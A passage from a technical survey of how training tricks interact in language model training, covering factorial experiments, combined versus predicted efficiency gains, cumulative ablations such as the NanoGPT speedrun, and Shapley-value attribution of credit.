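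The largest main effect, the gain from expert models, may come from extra capacity as well as from routing tokens to different experts. The expert models use about as many parameters per token as the baseline, but they contain 161 million in total, about three times as many as the baseline. Sengupta also tuned one learning rate per optimizer instead of one per recipe, so some of the interactions could be artifacts of unequal tuning.

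During development, a faulty GPU routine let the model see the next token, but only at one layer width, so tests at smaller widths missed it. Sengupta fixed the fault before the final runs, but a bug that affects only some recipes could easily look like synergy between training tricks.

### Attention and memory in ATMA

Akbar (2026), in *ATMA*, trained a 378-million-parameter model once with each of 120 recipes, using 1 billion tokens per run. The recipes covered every combination of three types of attention, five kinds of regularization, and three on/off choices, one of which was a recurrent memory. Akbar trained the models on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve information from texts of 64,000 tokens.

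Adding the memory raised retrieval accuracy by 47.8 points with Akbar's design, Polar attention, and by 4.6 points with NoPE, which uses no position information. It made no difference with RoPE, the usual way of encoding positions. Based on these averages, Polar attention is about 1.5 points worse than NoPE without the memory but 41.7 points better with it. Testing either change alone on NoPE would have missed nearly all of the gain. The RoPE result is harder to interpret because accuracy was zero without the memory, so any harm from adding it could not have shown up as a drop.

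No recipe was repeated, but the memory helped Polar attention in all 20 combinations of the other choices, which is good evidence that the effect is real. The smaller NoPE effect ranged from −15 to +21 points. Retrieval from long texts can also vary widely between training runs. Akbar found three NoPE models that had nearly the same loss at 2,000 tokens but losses of 4.1, 9.9 and 10.8 nats at 256,000.

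### Reward-model edits and the KL penalty

Factorial experiments are still scarce in alignment tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, to test what happens when developers correct a reward model that overvalues formatting. They retrained the reward model in eight versions, each of which set a higher or lower reward for each of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of resources. A ninth version, retrained without changing these rewards, served as a placebo. The team trained six starting policies with 1.7 billion parameters against each version for 200 RL steps, making 54 runs in all. They used RLOO, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

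With two of the edits, answers grew until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. The team left these out, as planned. The remaining six edits are just enough to estimate an overall level, four main effects and one interaction. The effects at the end of training, converted to the definitions used here and measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt, were:

| Behaviour | Header reward | List reward | Summary reward | Resource reward | Headers × lists |
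|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | +2.74 | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.06 | +0.40 |
| List markers | 0.00 | +2.24 | −0.86 | −0.64 | −1.04 |
| Length | +0.18 | +0.54 | −0.92 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

A higher reward for lists added 2.8 standard deviations of list markers when the header reward was low and 1.7 when it was high. Early in training, at steps 20–30, this interaction had the opposite sign (+0.24). The interaction between summaries and resource lists could also be responsible, because the experimental design confounds the two interactions.

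Before training, the team recorded forecasts based on how closely each feature varied with the change in reward in sampled answers. The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the six starting policies agreed, and explained 82% of the size of the response. When the team repeated the six edits under GRPO with three of the starting policies, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 22 changes and explained 75% of the size of the response.

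A separate set of 18 runs crossed one edit, a higher reward for headers and lists, with three weights of the KL penalty. For the first 30 steps, the edit's effect grew at about the same speed under every weight. Over 400 steps, it levelled off at 7.4 extra formatting elements per answer with a weight of 0.0025 and at 3.9 with a weight of 0.01. The edit and the penalty therefore interact, but a short run wouldn't show it. Quadrupling the weight cut the effect by 47%, less than the 75% that theory predicts at the optimum of the penalized objective.

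Several forecasts failed. The most serious failure concerned quality, specifically which edits would widen the gap between the reward model's score and the score from two stronger judges. The forecast ranking of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking at steps 20–30, but −0.77 at steps 160–200. The team suspected that some versions spread their rewards more widely, which acts like a higher learning rate. They equalized the spread and predicted that the late ranking would match the forecast, but it reversed again, as it did under GRPO. The results at step 30 would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among these edits. Three real replacements of the reward model kept their order, so the reversal may be specific to edits that lower the reward for a common feature.

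Another 27 runs compared a reward increase with an equally large cut, again under three KL weights. The team expected quality to fall further after the cut under every weight, but this happened under only one. Relative to the early response to the increase, the early response to the cut was 44–61% of the forecast. Under the smallest KL weight, every answer after the cut reached the length limit.

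### Smaller factorial results in alignment tuning

The experiment on DPO and written reasoning described earlier is a complete 2×2, and *NGRPO* (2025) contains another. It tests two changes to GRPO, separately and together. One sets unequal clipping limits, and the other calculates advantages after adding an imaginary answer with the maximum reward to each group. On AIME 2025, the scores were 28.33 for GRPO, 28.48 with the clipping change, 29.56 with the advantage change and 30.54 with both. The paper calls this a "strong synergistic effect". The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 0.83 points on AIME 2025 and 0.34 on the AMC competition problems. This is weak evidence of synergy, because the paper lists a single score for each recipe and RL scores vary considerably between runs.

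*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 checkpoints across two base models and two datasets. The effect of fine-tuning on safety varied with the model, the dataset and the number of passes over the data. The paper describes these experiments as initial. They varied the fine-tuning conditions but did not cross several safety tricks with one another.

### The order of changes

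When two changes are applied one after the other, the two possible orders can produce different models. The interaction formula then gives one value for each order, and the difference between these values is the order effect.

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) measured how the order of changes made to a finished model affects the results. It covered three methods for editing facts, three for unlearning hazardous knowledge and four for compression, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across 417 compositions, order often mattered a great deal, but no single order was always best. It was better to edit before compressing with GPTQ, but after compressing with AWQ, a similar method. Unlearning generally worked better before compression.

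The size of the order effect also depended on which methods were paired. When the unlearning method was Gradient Difference, reversing the order changed edit success by 0.40 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.01 when it was RMU. General benchmarks can miss these effects. For one combination of editing and pruning, order changed edit success by 0.24 but left the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost the same.

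Training stages show similar interactions. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL can make a model much stronger but also make later distillation harmful. In this form of distillation, the model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. SFT models and distilled models with equal accuracy also responded very differently to later RL, so a score taken between stages is a poor guide to the next stage's effect.

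*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains survived later training for helpfulness, whereas most previous work found that further training erodes safety. The study looked at agents that carry out tasks, while much of the earlier work looked at chat.

### Size and repeatability

Dividing each interaction by the larger of the two main effects gives a rough way to compare studies with different metrics:

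| Study | Pair | Relative size | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | PPO's rule and code details | 0.1 to 1.1 | At least 80 agents each; sign differs between tasks |
| Sengupta | Muon and hybrid | 0.5 | Same sign in both seeds |
| Akbar | Polar attention (against NoPE) and memory | 1.6 | One run each, in 20 matched settings |
| Wang and colleagues | Header and list rewards | 0.1 (headers), 0.5 (lists) | Six starting policies |
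| *NGRPO* | Clipping and advantages | 0.5 (AIME) | One score each |

These are mostly pairs that stood out, so they overstate the typical interaction. Across all ten pairs in Sengupta's experiment, the average interaction is about 0.3 times the average main effect, which is still large enough to change the ranking of the smaller tricks.

Whether an interaction repeats across seeds depends heavily on the metric. In Sengupta's runs, the interactions from the two seeds correlated at 0.94, because validation loss is a smooth average over millions of tokens. Benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning is much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that detecting a 6.3-point gain takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point gain about 40. Repeating its own runs invalidated five conclusions already written down. Detecting a 6.3-point interaction would take about 22 seeds for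 each of four recipes, or 88 runs, far more than any of the 2×2 tables for language models contain.

There is almost no evidence on whether interactions persist as models grow. Sengupta's largest model has 161 million parameters, and Wang's team used only one policy size. Akbar trained the chosen recipe for about ten times as long but varied only the type of attention in those runs, so its interaction with memory is untested at that length.

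## Combined gains against predicted gains in pretraining

The five-ingredient study trained 16 recipes to estimate ten interactions, which is more than most pretraining teams will do. A smaller check needs only one run beyond those that measure each trick's gain separately. The team adds or multiplies the separate gains to predict the full recipe's result, then compares the prediction with a run that uses every trick.

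### One total for many interactions

For $k$ tricks, the combined gain minus the sum of the gains from adding each trick alone equals the sum of all the interactions. Five tricks have 26 interactions, 10 between pairs and 16 among three or more tricks. One combined run measures only their total, and a total near zero may mean that large interactions cancelled.

A small example comes from Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*, a blog post about a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters. Five changes each lowered the test loss when added alone: a higher, scheduled learning rate (by 0.090), removing dropout (0.050), weaker weight decay (0.049), bias terms in the attention layers (0.022) and gradient clipping (0.013). Thomas then trained three combinations:

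| Recipe | Sum of separate gains | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, no dropout, clipping | 0.153 | 0.101 |
| The same, with weaker weight decay | 0.202 | 0.114 |
| All five changes | 0.224 | 0.087 |

All five changes together kept 39% of the predicted gain and did slightly worse than the new learning rate alone. In the other two runs, the attention bias raised the loss by 0.027 when added to the other four changes, and the gain from weaker weight decay fell from 0.049 to 0.013 when it was added to the other four. The weaker decay lost about three quarters of its gain, so it probably overlaps with at least one of the other changes. Thomas instead took the fact that it still helped at the new learning rate as a sign that the two settings could be tuned separately. Training the 26 combinations he had not yet tried would have cost about $1,300, at roughly $50 each.

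Each of these figures comes from a single run. In an earlier post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), Thomas found that the random initial weights affect the loss quite a lot. Adding the attention bias changes those weights, so the bias's apparent harm could be due to chance.

An error in the baseline does the most damage. It enters all five separate gains but enters the combined gain only once, so the shortfall contains it four times. If Thomas's baseline run was unlucky by 0.02, that alone would create a false shortfall of 0.08, more than half of the 0.137 observed. If every run has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the total is

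$$\sigma\sqrt{1+k+(k-1)^2}$$

which is about 4.7σ for five tricks.

### Compute-equivalent gains since the LSTM

Forecasts of AI progress often multiply gains in efficiency. One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure by experiment.

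Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. If $L_{\text{old}}(C)$ and $L_{\text{new}}(C)$ are the losses that the two methods reach with compute $C$, the gain $f(C)$ satisfies

$$L_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)=L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

The gain can depend on $C$, so a single multiplier is only valid at a stated level of compute or loss.

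The old method is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. It was standard before the transformer was introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues used one LSTM layer and mostly followed a strong 2017 recipe, but they removed its dropout, which lowered the loss of a small test model from 6.5 to 5.9. A weaker baseline would have inflated the gains measured against it.

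To measure individual changes, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a validation loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
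| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

The combined test used a "Retro" transformer, which keeps AdamW but reverts the normalization, position encoding, activation and schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55× as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

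The combination therefore achieved 36% of the predicted multiplier, or 67% on a logarithmic scale (about 3.0 of the 4.4 predicted doublings). The logarithmic scale is the natural one for gains that are supposed to multiply, but a developer who budgeted for a 21.7× gain would still need 2.7 times the planned compute.

### Where the shortfall arises

Both comparisons show the same shortfall. The prediction of 21.7× includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, which the team measured as a single step. At a fixed loss, compute ratios multiply exactly, so that step is worth 7.9 / 1.33, or about 5.9×, in both the prediction and the result. Nearly all of the missing factor therefore comes from the four changes to the transformer. Their combined gain was 37% of the predicted multiplier, but only 23% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale.

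Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative" because the product of the separate gains exceeds the combined gain. They measured the separate gains by reverting parts of a modern model, as in a leave-one-out ablation, so this excess suggests that the parts need each other rather than that they are substitutes. Suppose there were only two parts, and removing either one reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.88, while removing both reduced it by a factor of 1.33. A transformer with just one of the modern parts would then be less efficient than one with neither. An add-one ablation that started from the Retro model would find that each part does harm, and the gain from combining them would look like strong synergy. With four parts, this reading is likely but not certain, as with the similar excess in VAPO.

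The team's explanation is an analogy with cars. A Model T engine in a modern car may perform worse than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Testing one old part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each modern part contributed.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The separate gains appear to come from individual training curves, while the 1.33× and 7.9× come from lines fitted to models of many sizes. A footnote gives the figures from individual curves as 2.7× and 5.9×. On that basis, the four changes together gained 2.7× against a predicted 3.55×, or 76% of the predicted multiplier, compared with 37% when the 1.33× figure is used. The fitted lines also use only data from $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations upward, but the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 below that range, at about $10^{15}$. The evidence therefore supports a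 modest shortfall better than the large one implied by the headline figures.

Neither version shows which parts depend on each other. The four changes have 11 interactions, and the experiment measured only their total. Reverting the parts two at a time would have taken six more configurations and could have identified the pair with the largest interaction. Without that information, the team spread the shortfall across all the transformer changes when it reconstructed the history of progress, shrinking their gains in proportion on a log scale.

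### Gains that grow with compute

A trick can also interact with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted the loss as

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a loss of 1.9 that no model can get below. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how quickly the loss falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain that grows as

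$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore almost doubles the transformer's advantage. The advantage grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. On a log scale, the interaction between architecture and compute over that range is log 29 − log 7.9, or a factor of 3.7. At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted lines give an advantage of about 77×.

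The paper's other scale-dependent gain comes from how developers divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 rule put most extra compute into larger models, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases size and data equally. Switching from the older rule to the newer one gives an estimated 3.7× gain at 2023 compute levels.

The paper treats the remaining changes as independent of scale, since the Retro transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern one. But if that small difference is real, it would double the combined gain from these changes between $10^{15}$ and $10^{22}$ operations. The paper's total gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, extrapolated nearly five orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% moves that total to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×.

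These results make it risky to rely on small ablations. A trick that has little effect in a small test may matter a great deal in a large run, and one that helps only small models may waste compute in a large run. Earlier work on optimizers, for example, found that speedups over AdamW shrank as models grew.

### Nearly additive gains in IMU-1

Gains sometimes do add up. Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, tested four changes to a 70-million-parameter transformer. Each row lists the reduction in training loss from adding one change to the same baseline:

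| Change | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the queries and keys in attention | 0.020 |
| Passing the first layer's attention values to later layers | 0.013 |
| Scaling normalization outputs by depth | 0.012 |
| A learned gate on each attention head | 0.002 |
| **Sum** | **0.047** |
| **All four together** | **0.053** |

Grigorev takes the extra 0.006 as a sign of synergy and suggests that the gate may help mainly when combined with query and key normalization. The evidence for this is weak, because the formula given earlier puts the standard error of the total at about 3.7σ for four tricks. If these runs varied as little as those in the five-ingredient study, the standard error would be 0.013, about twice the claimed synergy.

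The paper's optimizer ablation also lists the four changes together, this time with a gain of 0.047, exactly the sum of their individual gains. However, the baseline loss in that comparison is 3.297 instead of 3.247, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which is slightly larger than the gain. The safest reading is that the four gains are roughly additive.

Grigorev then added a new optimizer, NorMuon, and a form of weight decay that applies only when it would move a weight in the same direction as the optimizer's update. The full set lowered the loss from 3.297 to 3.125. On the final 430-million-parameter model, it lowered the loss from 2.438 to 2.328. This confirms that the full set helps a larger model, but not that every part does. The two models also used different tokenizers and training data, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to scale alone.

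### Changes that an agent accepted one by one

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported a more striking case, in which an AI agent tuned nanochat, his compact program for training small language models. The agent worked within a system called autoresearch, editing the training code, running it, and keeping an edit if the validation loss fell. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an account of Karpathy's post, the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model in two days. About 20 lowered the loss, and their gains were additive and carried over to a 24-layer model.

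nanochat's own *Leaderboard* confirms the combined result. It tracks the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations. The agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, with 8% fewer training tokens per parameter. The average CORE score still rose, from 0.257 over seven runs to 0.269 over five. Based on the spread of the seven earlier scores, the standard error of that difference is about 0.003, so the rise is unlikely to be due to luck.

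This is consistent with the shortfalls described above. Like Frey's adaptive method, the agent tests each change on top of those it has already accepted, so every change on the final list worked with the ones accepted before it. The changes that conflicted are among the roughly 680 it rejected, some of which might have helped the original baseline.

The procedure can also reject useful tricks that are tested too early. For example, it might have discarded reference mixing if that had been tested before length normalization.

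The claim that the gains are "additive" is also weaker than it sounds, because gains measured one on top of another always sum to the total, as in any cumulative ablation. A proper test would compare the combined gain with the sum of the 20 gains measured separately on the original baseline, and the leaderboard lists no such measurements. Some of the 20 may even be false positives. If 680 useless changes each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. The 24-layer runs show that the 20 changes work as a package, but they can't identify any that contribute nothing.

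Doubling the depth is also a limited test of scale. On the same leaderboard, the batch size of about 0.5 million tokens that Karpathy had tuned on the 12-layer model did not transfer to a 26-layer model, which did better with 1 million. Karpathy nevertheless expects large labs to use the same approach and, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), describes promoting the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales". Each step up would test whether the combined changes interact with model size.

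### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a later comment on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that a second round of autoresearch had cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, partly with ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public competition, contributors try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record comes with its training script, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors build on the previous script.

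METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup, or about 4.6% per record on average. According to a post collected by Backlist (2026), the record was 77.34 seconds by June, a total speedup of 35×.

The sequence is strong evidence that many small improvements can work together. It also shows how much each change improved on the best script at the time, apart from timing noise. But like any cumulative ablation, it can't show whether gains measured separately multiply when the changes are combined.

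The credit for the speedup also can't be divided fairly among the ideas behind it. METR attributes a 6.7× speedup to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0× to adapted ideas and 1.6× to ideas invented for the speedrun. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Most of the inventions therefore had to improve a recipe that was already fast, and they might have gained more or less if they had come first.

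The speedrun's best-known invention is the Muon optimizer, which appeared in the third record and later in large models such as Kimi K2. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a fork of the speedrun's code, notes that Muon's gain over a well-tuned AdamW on a modern architecture is still hard to determine. The fastest AdamW record took about 31 minutes, but it predates most of the other improvements. Measuring Muon's gain would require new runs that change only the optimizer.

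Failed attempts are missing too. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments behind one record that saved 0.6 seconds. Some of those ideas may have failed only because the current recipe already contained a substitute.

Even the list of successful changes needs to be read with care. One record came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the software library. Another team's AI agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window for months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 scalar parameters than with 64, probably because of how the GPUs read memory. A trick that changed that count could speed up or slow down training for reasons unrelated to learning.

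The combined tricks seem to transfer reasonably well to larger models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger at 124 million. Most of the progress on the competition's 350-million-parameter track came from scaling up the smaller track's recipe in essentially one step, which again tests the tricks only as a group.

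A change that was compatible when a team accepted it can also become harmful later. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two AI agents on a track that allows changes only to the optimizer, initialization and related settings. The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing old ones. Some components in one agent's recipe had been slowing training, and after thorough leave-one-out pruning, the recipe reached the target loss about 20 steps sooner in a run of roughly 2,900. The agent also retuned some settings during the pruning, which may account for part of the gain.

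## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In a cumulative record like the NanoGPT speedrun, an idea's credit depends on when someone tried it. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging a trick's gain over every possible order of adding the tricks. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are training tricks, and the payoff is the trained model's score.

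### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be a set of $k$ tricks and $v(S)$ the score of the recipe that uses only the tricks in $S$. The Shapley value of trick $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding trick $i$ to the tricks in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $k!$ orders in which exactly the tricks in $S$ come before $i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares $v(S)$ to a company's profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ come to work.

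In the invented benchmark with three tricks, there are six orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.5** | **3.5** | **3.0** |

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) calls them efficiency, null player, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means the values sum to the full recipe's gain, here 9 points. A null player, a trick that never changes the score, gets zero. Symmetry means two tricks that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit. Linearity means a trick's value on the average of two benchmarks is the average of its values on each.

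Because of the symmetry axiom, Shapley values split an interaction equally between the tricks involved. If two tricks add nothing separately but 4 points together, each gets credit for 2. The equal split is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't describe anything that happens during training.

The Shapley value resembles the main effect from a factorial experiment, and the two are identical when there are only two tricks. They diverge as tricks are added because the main effect weights all combinations of the other tricks equally, while the Shapley value weights all positions in the order of addition equally. With five tricks, a trick's gain over the baseline and its gain as the last addition to the full recipe together carry 40% of the weight in its Shapley value, but 12.5% in its main effect.

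### Length normalization and reference mixing

The RainbowPO runs described earlier include all four combinations of these two tricks, so the calculation is short. The win rates were 41.88 for plain DPO, 44.27 with length normalization, 40.18 with mixing and 47.45 with both.

| Order | Length normalization | Reference mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization first | +2.39 | +3.18 |
| Mixing first | +7.27 | −1.70 |
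| **Shapley value** | **+4.83** | **+0.74** |

The values sum to the total gain of 5.57, and mixing gets 13% of the credit. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the values for length-controlled win rates are 2.42 and 1.72, and mixing's share rises to 42%.

A trick's credit also depends on which other trick it is combined with. If rejection sampling replaces mixing, the same calculation gives length normalization 1.37 points and rejection sampling −0.03. Length normalization gets less than a third of its earlier credit, although both calculations use the same baseline and the same run with length normalization alone.

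Adding contextual scaling as a third trick requires eight comparable scores, which Zhao and colleagues did not publish. Mixing with contextual scaling (45.68) and the full recipe (51.66) exist only with the changed learning rate warm-up, while the baseline and the single-trick runs in the comparison use the original one. The other two pairs exist with both. Someone who ignored the difference could fill the table in two ways:

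| Trick | Original warm-up where available | Changed warm-up for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | 4.80 | 5.74 |
| Reference mixing | 2.63 | 1.28 |
| Contextual scaling | 2.35 | 2.76 |
| **Total** | **9.78** | **9.78** |

Mixing and contextual scaling swap places between the two columns. Both versions also credit the three tricks with whatever the warm-up contributed. Treating the warm-up as a fourth trick would fix this but would require 16 scores, and the published runs supply only 11, even counting the further-tuned DPO run. The difference between the columns may also be mostly noise.

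### Scores as sums of dividends

The relation between the Shapley value and ordinary ablations becomes clearer if the score is written as a sum of dividends, one for each subset of tricks:

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}m(S),\qquad m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

The dividend $m(S)$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the tricks in $S$ are present. For the empty set it is the baseline score, for a single trick it is the gain over the baseline, and for a pair it is the interaction between the two tricks. In the invented benchmark, the dividends are 40 for the empty set, 4 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C, −3 for A with B, and 4 for B with C. The other two are zero. The recipe with B and C therefore scores 40 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 48.

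Each kind of ablation assigns these dividends differently:

| Method | Credit for a trick | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | Its own dividend only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | Every dividend that includes it, in full | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | An equal share of every dividend that includes it | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 9 |

A cumulative ablation gives each dividend to whichever member of the subset the team adds last, because the dividend first appears at that step. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same dependence on order in bank forecasts. Across all orders, each of three tricks comes last among the three a third of the time, so averaging gives each a third of their joint dividend:

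$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Adding up the losses from leave-one-out ablations counts a pair's dividend twice and a three-way dividend three times. This is how the losses in the VAPO table could sum to more than twice the recipe's total gain.

### Equal values for different situations

A Shapley value combines a trick's own gain with its share of the interactions, so very different pairs of tricks can have the same values. In each row below, both tricks get 1.5:

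| Relation | Either trick alone | Both together | Cost of dropping one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Additive tricks | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each useless without the other | 0 | 3 | 3 | +3 |

A developer who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell that dropping one of the two substitutes would lose none of the gain, or that dropping one trick from the last pair would lose all of it.

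The attention gate in Sengupta's five-ingredient experiment is a real example. Averaged over the other ingredients, the gate gained 9.8 thousandths of a nat without the Muon optimizer and lost 13.4 with it. Its main effect is the average of the two, −1.8, which looks like no effect. The gate's Shapley value should be close to this if higher-order interactions are small.

The Shapley interaction index supplies the missing information. For tricks $i$ and $j$, it averages their interaction over the combinations of the other tricks:

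$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-2)!}{(k-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

For two tricks this is the ordinary interaction, so the index is −3, 0 and +3 for the three rows of the table. With more tricks, a pair's index is its own dividend plus half of each three-way dividend that includes it, a third of each four-way one, and so on. On average, two tricks overlap if their index is negative and reinforce each other if it is positive. The averaging can still hide a three-way effect. Adding the index to the Shapley values would count interactions twice, since each value already includes a share of them.

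### Hyperparameters as players

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to hyperparameters, the adjustable settings of a training procedure. Its ablation game compares a default configuration with a tuned one. For each subset of settings, it uses tuned values for that subset and defaults for the rest, and the payoff is performance on validation data. This has the same structure as turning tricks on and off.

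Their tunability game instead measures the best score achievable by tuning only the settings in the subset. Tuning an extra setting can't lower that best score, so the Shapley values in this game are never negative.

For a transformer language model, the initial learning rate received most of the credit in the ablation game, but in the tunability game it and the optimizer's momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction. The tuner had adjusted the learning rate, but adjusting momentum could have produced a similar gain. An ablation of the finished configuration couldn't show this because the tuner had hardly changed momentum.

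Wever and colleagues also found many interactions among large groups of settings, but a summary limited to groups of three or fewer reproduced every combination's score almost perfectly. This is encouraging for experiments that need fewer runs, though settings on these benchmarks may interact less than tricks that fix the same problem.

In another test, a tuner that adjusted each setting separately handled the individual settings well but missed gains that depended on changing several together. Greedy searches like the one behind RainbowPO could miss similar gains.

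Finally, the team used different methods to pick the two most important settings, then tuned only those two. Tuning the settings with the highest Shapley values gave better results than tuning those picked by functional ANOVA, an older method that divides up the variance in scores. They attribute this to the Shapley value including a share of the interactions, while the ANOVA ranking used only each setting's separate effect.

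### Compute and algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient, and it also uses Shapley values to divide the credit for progress. The team fitted a formula to about 231 published models. The loss depends on model size and the amount of data, and each of these counts for more every year as algorithms improve. The four players are larger models, more data, more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data. The payoff is the reduction in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The formula predicts the perplexity of every combination, so the team didn't have to train a model for each one.

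| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The team's summary is that scaling accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%.

These shares depend heavily on the scale used to measure the payoff. The paper estimates that physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, while algorithms contributed the factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two factors add without an interaction, and algorithms get 42% of the credit. On the raw scale, effective compute grew by the product of the two factors, about 22 billion, and nearly all of that growth is interaction. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so algorithms get 50%, and would get almost the same share if their factor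 were 100 or 100,000. When the payoff is measured in perplexity, their share from the 2012 network to GPT-3 is 19%. The slight difference in periods can't explain a range this wide.

The preferred formula assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of resources at every scale, but in later experiments by Gundlach's team, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If that pattern holds, much of the progress required both the new architecture and the extra compute, and no experiment can determine each one's true share of that joint gain.

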